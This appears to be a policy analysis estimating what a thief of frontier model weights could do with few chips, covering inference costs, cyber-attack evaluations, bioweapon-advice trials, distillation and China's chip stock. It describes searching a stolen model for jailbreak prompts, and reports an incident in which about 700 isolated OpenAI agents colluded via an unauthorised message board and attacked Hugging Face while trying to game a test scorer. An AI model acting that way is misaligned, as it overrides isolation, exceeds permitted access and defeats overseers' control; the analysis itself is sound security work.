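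Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists 14 successful attempts, which cost between $47 and $1,384 each and less than $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money spent produced no proof. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, likewise cautions that the cost of any failed attempts has to be added to the reported bill of about $2,000 for an earlier set of results. More problems were solved soon afterwards, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI.

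A $220,000 search doesn't require a huge fleet of chips, even when 98% of the spending goes to failed attempts. Assuming that a chip rents for $3 an hour and all the money went on chips, it would pay for about 73,000 chip-hours. A fleet of 1,000 chips supplies that in about three days. OpenAI's prices presumably include some profit, which would shorten the time, while older chips would lengthen it.

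### One fleet at three levels of effort

A fleet of 1,000 H800s running a model like DeepSeek-V3 as efficiently as DeepSeek did in February 2025 would generate about 93 billion tokens a day, or about 93 million per chip. Suppose an ordinary task takes 10,000 tokens.

| Tokens per task | Time per task at 21 tokens a second | Tasks per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 minutes | 9.3 million |
| 100,000 (10 times) | 80 minutes | 930,000 |
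| 1,000,000 (100 times) | 13 hours | 93,000 |

The fleet runs about 51,000 copies in every row, but each copy takes longer to finish when the task needs more tokens. The last row overstates what the fleet can do if the million tokens form one continuous text, because DeepSeek-V3's cache for a text that long would need 70 GB, nearly all of a chip's memory. The row is more accurate if the model makes many shorter attempts at the same task.

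The thief can choose a different level of effort for each task. If 1,000 tasks a day get the highest effort, they use a billion tokens, about 1% of the fleet's output, and the remaining chips can still do 9.2 million ordinary tasks. Ord notes that users can apply 1,000 times the normal amount of compute to a hard mathematical problem and nothing extra to an easy one, whereas a larger model uses more compute on every task. He expects long reasoning to help most with problems whose answers are easy to check and with work that takes people a long time. A thief with few chips can therefore get the model's best performance on the tasks that matter most, but giving a million tasks a day the highest effort would take nearly 11,000 chips.

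A thief who concentrates tokens in this way might also find abilities the developer missed. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the same weights can produce qualitatively different results at different inference budgets, and that safety tests at a fixed budget don't show what a model can do with longer reasoning.

### Reasoning that comes with the weights

Ord's conclusion about theft applies to inference that users pay for after training. Developers can also use inference during training, and a thief who steals the trained model gets the benefit of that inference.

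The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It began with a network that suggested moves at random. Before each move in a practice game, a search program ran the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, and so found better moves than the network suggested alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves chosen by the search, and repeated the cycle over millions of games. According to Ord, the final network played at about the level of a human professional without any search, with a rating of 3,055. With search it reached 5,185, far above the best humans. A thief with the weights and hardly any chips would have had a professional-level player at once, without running the practice games, but would have needed more computation to run the search that made it superhuman.

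A developer of language models could do something similar by having a model reason at length, keeping the answers that pass a check, and training a successor to give those answers directly. Ord says in the GovAI version that no laboratory was known to have made the full cycle work for language models, and counts this as a reason for doubt. Ruiloba Portilla also finds only circumstantial evidence for it. There is clearer evidence of a milder form of the same trade, in which developers increasingly train smaller models on more text than would be most efficient for training alone, because small models are cheaper to run. Models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of the training budget. Making models smaller in this way also reduces the number of chips a thief needs.

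The benefit to the thief is less clear for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Ord argues that it improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. If so, the thief steals the skill but still needs enough chips to generate the long outputs. Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts for o1 that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that better training methods have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since. The more efficient it becomes, the more of a model's ability a thief can use without generating extra tokens.

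### How long the extra cost lasts

Ord and Epoch AI agree that new abilities often need long outputs, which users pay for on every task. Their larger disagreement is about how long this expense will limit use. Ord expects it to persist, so that practical use of agents falls further behind what they can do in tests. Epoch AI expects it to fade, because the cost of any given result falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2 cost more per token.

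Ord's cost comparison included only models that were the best available when they came out, so it couldn't show how quickly the price of matching an old result falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the progress on advanced tests required more expensive models, but also that the price of reaching any given score fell remarkably fast. Epoch AI's case is stronger for year-old results, while Ord's is stronger for the newest ones, which are presumably the reason to steal a frontier model.

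But a thief can't count on the full decline Epoch AI reports, because the drop from 43 million tokens to 5 million came from switching to a different model. Someone who stole o4-mini in April would still have had the same model in December, and it would have needed about as many tokens as before. Better serving software and newer chips reduce the cost of running any model, if the thief can get them. To use fewer tokens, the thief has to steal again or train the model further. Distilling it into a smaller model would also help, but distillation itself requires chips, and Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle than their test scores suggest.

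## Which uses of an AI model grow with the number of copies?

A shortage of chips limits how many copies of a stolen model a thief can run, and how much the thief loses depends on what the missing copies would have done. With half the copies, a company that sells access to the model earns about half as much, a research programme slows down by somewhat less than half, and a government that wants one good answer to one question is barely affected.

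### Three shapes

Let *x* be the number of copies a thief runs, as a fraction of the number it would run if it could buy chips freely. Value can then follow one of three rough shapes:

$$V = x \qquad V = x^{a} \qquad V = f + (1 - f)\,x$$

The first grows in proportion to the number of copies. The second flattens if *a* is between zero and one, so each extra copy adds less than the one before. The third, used in the earlier toy calculation, gives a threshold when *f* is large, meaning that a handful of copies delivers most of the value.

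| Shape | Value with half the copies | With a tenth | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Flattening, *a* = 0.75 | 59% | 18% | 3% |
| Flattening, *a* = 0.5 | 71% | 32% | 10% |
| Threshold, *f* = 0.9 | 95% | 91% | 90% |

The way a use's value grows with the number of copies can change as copies are added. The value of translating a country's business letters grows in proportion to the number of copies until they can handle all the letters, and beyond that point more copies add nothing.

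### Economic uses

In a RAND commentary, Heim treats economic value as proportional to computing power, since the number of "virtual employees" in fields such as drug discovery and logistics grows with it. He compares AI chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still build one flagship product, but it can't make many units or try out many other products. A country short of chips would also be less able to sell AI services abroad, which Heim counts as a loss of influence as well as income.

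Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough to generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for each hour of human work, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

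The central estimate is about 15 workers per chip, so 100,000 such chips would supply about 1.5 million workers. That is about 0.2% of China's workforce of more than 700 million, which suggests that the economy as a whole is far from having too many copies. But the estimate covers only tasks that the models can already do. Epoch AI stresses that people can do many tasks that current models can't do with any amount of computation, so adding copies wouldn't help with those tasks.

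Usage in 2026 also suggests that customers want more tokens than the world's chips can supply. Emberson and Sevilla's May 2026 newsletter, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025. By mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it was processing 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 average.

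But this demand is concentrated in a few kinds of work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public interface. Anthropic counted more than 3,000 kinds of work task in ordinary conversations with Claude, and the ten most common made up 24% of the total. A million and a half digital workers would be a very small addition to a national workforce but a very large addition to its programmers. If most of them write software, the returns from adding more could fall in that field long before the economy as a whole has enough digital workers.

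People to check the work are the shortage with the best evidence. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* connects this to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If people have to do a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times faster, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + (1 - h)/s}$$

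If checking takes a fifth of the time, speeding up the rest of the work tenfold makes the whole process 3.6 times faster, and speeding it up a hundredfold makes the process 4.8 times faster. A firm with a tenth of the copies, and therefore only the tenfold speedup, would get about three quarters of the output. Output would again grow in proportion to the number of copies if AI took over the checking, which companies have a strong incentive to attempt.

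Data can also limit how many copies are useful. A copy that forecasts a shop's sales needs the shop's records, and a hundred copies reading the same records will produce nearly the same forecast. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* predicts a "conversion gap" between countries and firms that can turn advanced AI into useful work and those that can't. A thief without that ability couldn't gain it by adding chips.

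### Research

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the company's research.

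Thirty thousand agents is not many for a state. If an H800 can run 4 to 38 copies of a closed model, as guessed earlier, they would need between 800 and 7,500 chips, or more if their sessions are long. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one leading developer could run far more. It divides OpenAI's daily output of about 10 trillion tokens by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models use to do a day's worth of research, and gets 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that future models match human experts and take no more compute to run than today's.

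Twenty million researchers wouldn't make discoveries 20 million times faster than one. Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

$$\text{growth rate of technology} = \alpha \, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached, and *α* is a constant. The exponent *β* describes how much harder ideas become to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Because this growing difficulty slows equally advanced rivals by the same proportion, the difference in their speed depends on *λ*, which describes how well people or agents can work in parallel without repeating each other's work.

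*λ* is usually set at 0.75. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that at this value, 100 times the effort makes research only about 30 times faster. A laboratory with 3,000 agents would progress at 18% of the speed of one with 30,000. The evidence for 0.75 is fairly thin. The same paper cites one study that supports any value above 0.5 and another that points to a value nearer 1 for AI. At 0.5 the smaller laboratory would reach 32% of the larger one's speed, and at 1 it would reach 10%.

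Chan and colleagues use a much higher figure, 1.40, which they get by averaging estimates for three areas of AI research. Doubling the number of researchers would then make progress 2.6 times faster, which is hard to believe if researchers often duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers in the historical data, so it may explain some of the progress attributed to researchers.

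If *λ* is 1.40, however, a shortage of chips is far worse for research than for office work. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, AI systems do all the research and better software lets the same chips run more of them, so each advance speeds up the next. They calculate that the pace would increase tenfold in about 17 months. If we apply their equation to a thief who starts with the same model and a tenth of the chips, each step takes 25 times as long, so the thief would need about 36 years to get as far. If *λ* is 0.75, each step would still take 5.6 times as long. These figures greatly overstate the likely lag, because they assume that the thief never buys more chips, copies an idea or steals a newer model.

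Experiments need chips too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a combination of thinking, which depends on the chips running AI researchers, and computing power for experiments. As a simple case, suppose the two matter equally and

$$\text{research effort} = \sqrt{\text{copies} \times \text{chips for experiments}}$$

Doubling the copies alone then raises research effort by 41%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. An actor with a tenth of the chips has a tenth of both inputs, and so a tenth of the effort, before any loss or gain from working in parallel. Returns therefore diminish quickly when a laboratory adds only copies, but much less when it adds chips. Much of the discussion of diminishing returns to AI researchers is about adding only copies, whereas export controls affect the number of chips.

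Estimates vary widely on how much AI progress would speed up if AI companies' staff worked faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that employees would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of progress, while Anthropic's estimate implies closer to 40 times. If progress grows as a power of staff speed, even the lower figure gives an exponent of only 0.43. That figure also assumes the same people working faster, which is probably more useful than having more people, since a faster worker doesn't have to coordinate with anyone new.

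There may also be a limit to how much adding copies can speed up research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that the standard equation sets no limit on the speed of research if there are enough researchers. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it has, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. Copies of one model also tend to share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But copies can share code and results without years of training, so the limit may be far higher for AI than for people. Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied where it lies, and proposes giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents and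 measuring when they begin to repeat each other's work.

The best evidence from inside a company doesn't show a ceiling yet. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times and says that METR observed no strong diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. They also can't infer *λ* from a doubling of speed without knowing how much the number and quality of agents grew.

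In other sciences, the gains from running more copies depend on how much the research relies on the physical world. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* models AI's effect on a field using the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. In drug development, the gains level off early because patients have to take the drug and doctors have to wait for the results. In mathematics, they are closer to proportional to the number of copies, at least when the copies work on separate problems, since a proof of one theorem doesn't usually have to wait for a proof of another.

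### Military uses

Military uses of AI need very different amounts of computing power. For each use, the relationship suggested here between the number of copies and military results is inferred from how the task works, not measured.

Processing intelligence is the clearest example of a use whose value grows with the number of copies. Suppose an agency wants a model of DeepSeek-V3's size to read a billion intercepted messages a day, each 500 tokens long, and write a 50-token summary of each. At the speeds DeepSeek reported, this would take about 1,800 H800s. A closed model with 500 billion active parameters might need 24,000. Value would grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies as long as there were unread messages and all were equally promising. In practice, messages are seldom equally promising, and an agency that can read only a tenth of them will start with the best sources,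 so further copies add less. Human analysts also have to act on what the copies find, which limits the gains as it does in software. A modest fleet can still process a lot of text, since the smaller model would need only about 18 H800s for ten million messages a day. Video, which many surveillance programmes depend on, takes far more computation per hour of material.

The benefit of extra copies probably levels off sooner in logistics. An army has a limited number of vehicles, depots and units to supply, and once the copies have a good plan for each, more planning won't increase the fuel supply. Military software is more like civilian software. An armed force that wants to rewrite and test thousands of old programs can use many copies, but it needs people it trusts to approve the results.

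Weapons in the field mostly don't use copies in a data centre. A drone that must stay on target after jamming cuts its radio link needs a model that runs on a small onboard chip, which is far too small to hold even DeepSeek-V3. The number of these models depends on how many drones the country builds. A stolen frontier model could still help engineers write the drone's software or train its small model, but that is research done before the battle.

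Military value also depends on the opponent's capabilities, so it can grow faster than the number of copies. Chan and colleagues suggest that rapid AI progress could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. If two sides are racing to find and close the same weaknesses, the side with a tenth as many copies may lose nearly every time, though this matters less to a state that needs only one flaw its opponent hasn't found.

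### Putting the uses together

| Use | Likely shape | What limits the value of more copies |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access to the model, office work across an economy | Roughly proportional at the scale of 2026 | Customers, and tasks the model can do |
| Separate mathematical problems | Roughly proportional | Problems worth solving |
| Software in one organisation | Flattening | People to check the work |
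| AI research | Flattening with copies, less so with chips | Duplicated effort, chips for experiments |
| Drug development | Flattening early | Trials and laboratories |
| Intelligence processing | Roughly proportional, then flat | Useful material, analysts |
| Military logistics | Flattening | Vehicles, fuel and supplies |
| One decisive answer, such as a serious software flaw | Threshold | Quality of the model |

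A thief can put its copies into the most valuable uses first, so total value grows more slowly than the number of copies even if the value of each use is proportional to the copies assigned to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has three uses that can each occupy up to 100,000 copies, worth $100, $20 and $5 an hour per copy. With 300,000 copies, it earns $12.5 million an hour. A country with the same uses but only 30,000 copies puts them all into the first and earns $3 million an hour, which is 24% of the value from 10% of the copies. Heim's tenfold advantage in virtual employees would then give only about a fourfold advantage in income.

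## What can a thief do with only a few chips?

With a few hundred chips, a thief can search widely used programs for serious flaws, attack small networks, get expert advice and write training material for another model. Several of these uses deliver most of their value with a modest number of copies, so they are the strongest objection to the claim that a stolen model is worth little to a thief who can't run many copies. The amount of harm these uses would do is much less certain than the number of chips they need.

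### The smallest useful installation

For low-volume work, the main difficulty is fitting one replica of the model in memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters, about six times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would need 125 H800s just to hold its weights at one byte each, or 63 at four bits. With room for the KV cache, 160 chips (20 ordinary servers) is a generous guess for one of the largest closed models. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 can fit on one server.

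The estimates below assume 160 H800s running a model with 500 billion active parameters, the top of the range guessed earlier for closed models. If an agent writes 1% of its tokens and reads the rest, 100 million tokens take about 42 chip-hours at DeepSeek's published speeds, adjusted for the larger model. DeepSeek ran a large, well-tuned service on fairly short texts. A small team working with long texts might get a fifth of that efficiency and need about 210 chip-hours.

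When a developer publishes only what a task cost, the estimates assume that all the money was spent on chips at $3 an hour. This probably overstates the chips needed, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI adds a 70% margin to its computing costs when it sells to the public.

### Attacking networks and finding flaws

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture completely, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million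 tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model captured the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured the same network in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also captured a second network, which no model had captured before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

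Ten attempts use at most a billion tokens, which take 420 to 2,100 chip-hours to process, or 3 to 13 hours on 160 chips. The costs of smaller tests in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* also suggest that attempts need little compute. Attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, the price of 3 to 20 chip-hours. Those tests used models from November 2025 and earlier, which were probably cheaper to run than Mythos Preview.

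AISI made its networks easier than most real targets, though. The model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders and wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can take over small, weakly defended systems once it has network access, but says it can't tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

Finding previously unknown flaws is also cheap. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about 1,000 runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash any machine running OpenBSD, and produced several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which many video services use, cost about $10,000.

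An installation of 160 chips would finish the OpenBSD search in less than two days, so it could do about 200 searches of that size a year. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Many searches would find nothing an attacker could use. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* puts the cost of finding a flaw worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that the flaw is serious.

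### The scale of the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what several hundred agents can do to a company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they were mostly trying to learn how an automated test would score them. Working together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, which suggests that a few hundred copies can do things that ten can't.

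It's hard to say how many chips this took, partly because OpenAI withheld some figures on the length of the agents' transcripts. At the rates given earlier for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1,200 agents would need about 330 H200s, or 10 of the chips in a GB300 rack. If OpenAI's models need ten times as much compute, those figures become 3,300 and 100.

Prices suggest an even higher number of chips. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that 100 coding agents cost one developer $1.3 million in a month, or about $300,000 with a cheaper setup. At $3 per chip-hour, 1,200 such agents would take between 1,700 and 7,200 chips. A thief with 160 H800s probably couldn't run a large model on that scale, though one with 100 or so of the newest chips might. A smaller group of agents might also have managed the same intrusion more slowly, but METR's findings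 don't settle whether it could have.

### Advice on biological and chemical weapons

Advice takes so little computing that chip controls have almost no effect on it. The best evidence on token use comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an eight-week trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens. Even if all 77 people with access to AI had used that many, one server could easily have handled the total of about 108 million, which is roughly the token budget for one attempt at AISI's network.

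The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. Their tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group (four people) and 6.6% of the internet-only group (five people) did. That difference is too small to draw a conclusion from by itself. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

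So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Still, people who used more tokens did no better at growing cells, the task with enough successes to check, so a lack of computing probably didn't hold them back. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants had trouble getting good answers out of the models and spotting bad ones.

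The trial doesn't show how much a model from late 2026 would help, because participants used models from mid-2025, with GPT-5 arriving only in the last weeks. It also gives little evidence about a state, which would give the model to trained scientists who know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial does resemble a theft in one way, because the models ran without the separate safety filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests.

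Answering questions about chemical weapons would probably take similarly few tokens, though the trial didn't test them. For both kinds of weapon, a lack of materials, equipment and practical skill is likely to limit the thief long before a lack of chips does.

### Planning, studying the model and teaching another

Suppose an intelligence agency gives the model 1,000 difficult questions a day about a few priority targets and allows a million tokens for each. That comes to a billion tokens a day, which 160 chips can process in 3 to 13 hours. Ten times as many chips would help only if the agency had more questions worth asking.

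The quality of the answers is less certain. The Decoder, citing AISI, reports that extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work, for instance by running a program, and helps very little when feedback is missing or late. A plan for a crisis that may never happen gets hardly any feedback. Extra computing probably helps more with tasks such as translating documents, comparing them and finding contradictions, because an analyst can check the results.

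A thief could also search the stolen model for weaknesses that affect the version its owner sells. On its own chips, the thief can try a million prompts to find ones that make the model ignore its instructions, without the owner seeing the failed attempts. If the model reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500 for each prompt, this takes between 10 hours and two days on 160 chips. A reliable trick might then work against every company that has given the model access to its email or files.

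But the owner can retrain the model or add filters that aren't part of the weights, so some tricks would never work and others would stop working later. Companies can also limit the damage by restricting what their agents may do. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this third among the top priorities in AI security.

Using the stolen model's answers to train a domestic model, known as distillation, takes more computing but not a large fleet of chips. Generating ten billion tokens of answers would occupy 160 chips for 5 to 26 days. The six Chinese companies that American agencies accused of distillation got such answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok without stealing any weights, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

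Having the weights would mainly let the thief avoid account bans and see the model's full reasoning, which developers often hide. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, describes a flaw that let researchers move reasoning between OpenAI's models, potentially making distillation cheaper. Training the domestic model on this material takes more chips, but if the training works, 160 chips will have helped improve a model that the whole country can run on all its chips.

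| Use | Tokens or cost | Chip-hours | Time on 160 H800s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts at AISI's 32-step network | Up to 1 billion tokens | 420 to 2,100 | 3 to 13 hours |
| Searching one large program for flaws | Under $20,000 | Under 6,700 | Under 2 days |
| Laboratory advice for 77 people over eight weeks | Up to 108 million tokens | 130 to 660 | 1 to 4 hours |
| A day's questions on priority targets | 1 billion tokens | 420 to 2,100 | 3 to 13 hours |
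| A million prompts to test for weaknesses | 2 billion tokens | 1,600 to 8,100 | 10 hours to 2 days |
| Material for teaching another model | 10 billion tokens | 20,000 to 100,000 | 5 to 26 days |

These times are based only on the chips' total capacity, so a single long task can take longer. The laboratory row assumes that the models wrote half of the tokens.

### Does a serious campaign need more copies?

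A campaign against a whole country's companies does need many attempts. At the less efficient rate, 160 chips can make about 18 attempts a day at 100 million tokens each, or 6,600 a year. Even if a third succeeded, as in AISI's April test, the thief would capture about 2,200 small networks a year. Real networks with defenders would take more tokens, and more attempts would fail. A thief with a hundred times as many chips could attack far more targets before word of the first attacks spread.

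However, a small fleet limits how many targets the thief can attack much more than it limits the thief's capability against any one of them. In its cyber tests, AISI found that only about 8% of tasks needed 10 million tokens or more. The advantage of a large budget seems to be growing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models usually reach higher scores with large budgets, because they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. But the largest budget tested was 100 million tokens per attempt, which 160 chips could easily supply.

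### Skilled people and access

Attackers also need people to choose targets, get into networks and make use of what they find. This need limits the harm, but it isn't evidence that a shortage of chips does. If a team of 50 hackers can follow up only ten openings a week, having enough chips to find a thousand adds little, so a thief with few chips is at little disadvantage.

The need for skilled people may also be shrinking. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. No human hacker directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A state that already has hackers and spies could probably get more from each copy than either example suggests.

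### Can defenders find the flaws first?

Defenders can run the same models on far more chips than a thief who has only a few. Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that protecting a system now means using more tokens to find its flaws than attackers will use to exploit them. On this view, chip controls are valuable even against attackers with few chips, because they help defenders use more tokens than those attackers can.

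Defenders have started well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview. Within about a month, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Searching 1,000 programs as thoroughly as OpenBSD was searched would take about 760 chips running for a year and cost about $20 million, which the leading AI companies could easily afford.

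Repairing the flaws is much slower. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. The true share fixed was higher than this 14%, because the count misses some fixes and came early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get. Companies repaired their own code faster. Still, in a July survey of more than 80 American security leaders, reported by Help Net Security, 37% said their biggest obstacle was finding more flaws than they could fix.

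A thief needs only one flaw that the defenders haven't repaired. If they have repaired a share *p* of the serious flaws in a program, and the thief finds *k* of them at random, the chance that at least one still works is

$$1 - p^k$$

If defenders have repaired 90% of the flaws and the thief finds ten, the chance that at least one is still unrepaired is 65%. If they have repaired 99%, it falls to about 10%. The formula overstates the thief's chance if both sides' models tend to find the same flaws, and understates it if many users are slow to install repairs. Defenders with many chips can therefore win, but only once they have repaired nearly every flaw. More chips will speed that up only if AI takes over much of the checking and repair. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

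Investigating an attack can also take more computing than the attack itself. OpenAI's agents searched more than 7 billion log entries after the Hugging Face intrusion, and Fortune estimates that the search used $4 million to $15 million of computing. Even at the highest price given above, running 1,200 agents for five days would cost about $2.6 million.

### States and criminal groups

No realistic export control would stop China from running a few hundred chips. DeepSeek alone was using about 1,800 H800s to serve its customers in February 2025, and 160 chips is less than a tenth of that. A Chinese agency with stolen weights would therefore get nearly all of the model's value for espionage, sabotage or weapons advice. Export controls would still deny it much of the value of running the model across an economy or a large research programme. Preventing theft protects better against the low-volume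 uses than export controls do, but Gekker and colleagues warn that states pose threats no AI company can handle alone.

Criminal groups have far fewer chips, but they need fewer and can rent them. At $3 per chip-hour, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour and 160 chips cost about $11,500 a day. A successful gang could afford the larger amount for a week or two. Export controls are a poor way to stop this because they mainly restrict which countries can buy chips, and a gang can rent a server in an unrestricted country.

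Some criminals already do so with open-weight models. The security firm Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of these models rose sharply, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026).

Others rely on stolen access instead. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes Jet Night, a service that offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, almost certainly with stolen keys. Jet Night has had several outages, probably because victims noticed and cancelled the keys. A gang running a frontier model's weights on rented servers wouldn't have that problem, although the rental company could still shut the servers down.

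## How many AI chips does China have, and how far do export controls limit them?

The best public estimate is that China had access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s around the start of 2026, including chips that its companies rent in other countries. American export controls have kept most of the best chips out of China. For much of 2026, the Chinese government also held back chips that the US government had approved. If China stole a model and wanted to run it widely, it could lift its own restrictions at once, but it could not lift the American controls.

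### The stock by source

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many AI chips Chinese companies get through each channel and adds up the results. It converts every type of chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing the chip's peak processing speed by the H100's.

| Source | Best estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
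| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About 1.8 million of the total is in China itself. The H100e unit understates how well some of these chips run inference, especially the H20, a slower Nvidia chip with fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but they count as only 224,000 H100e.

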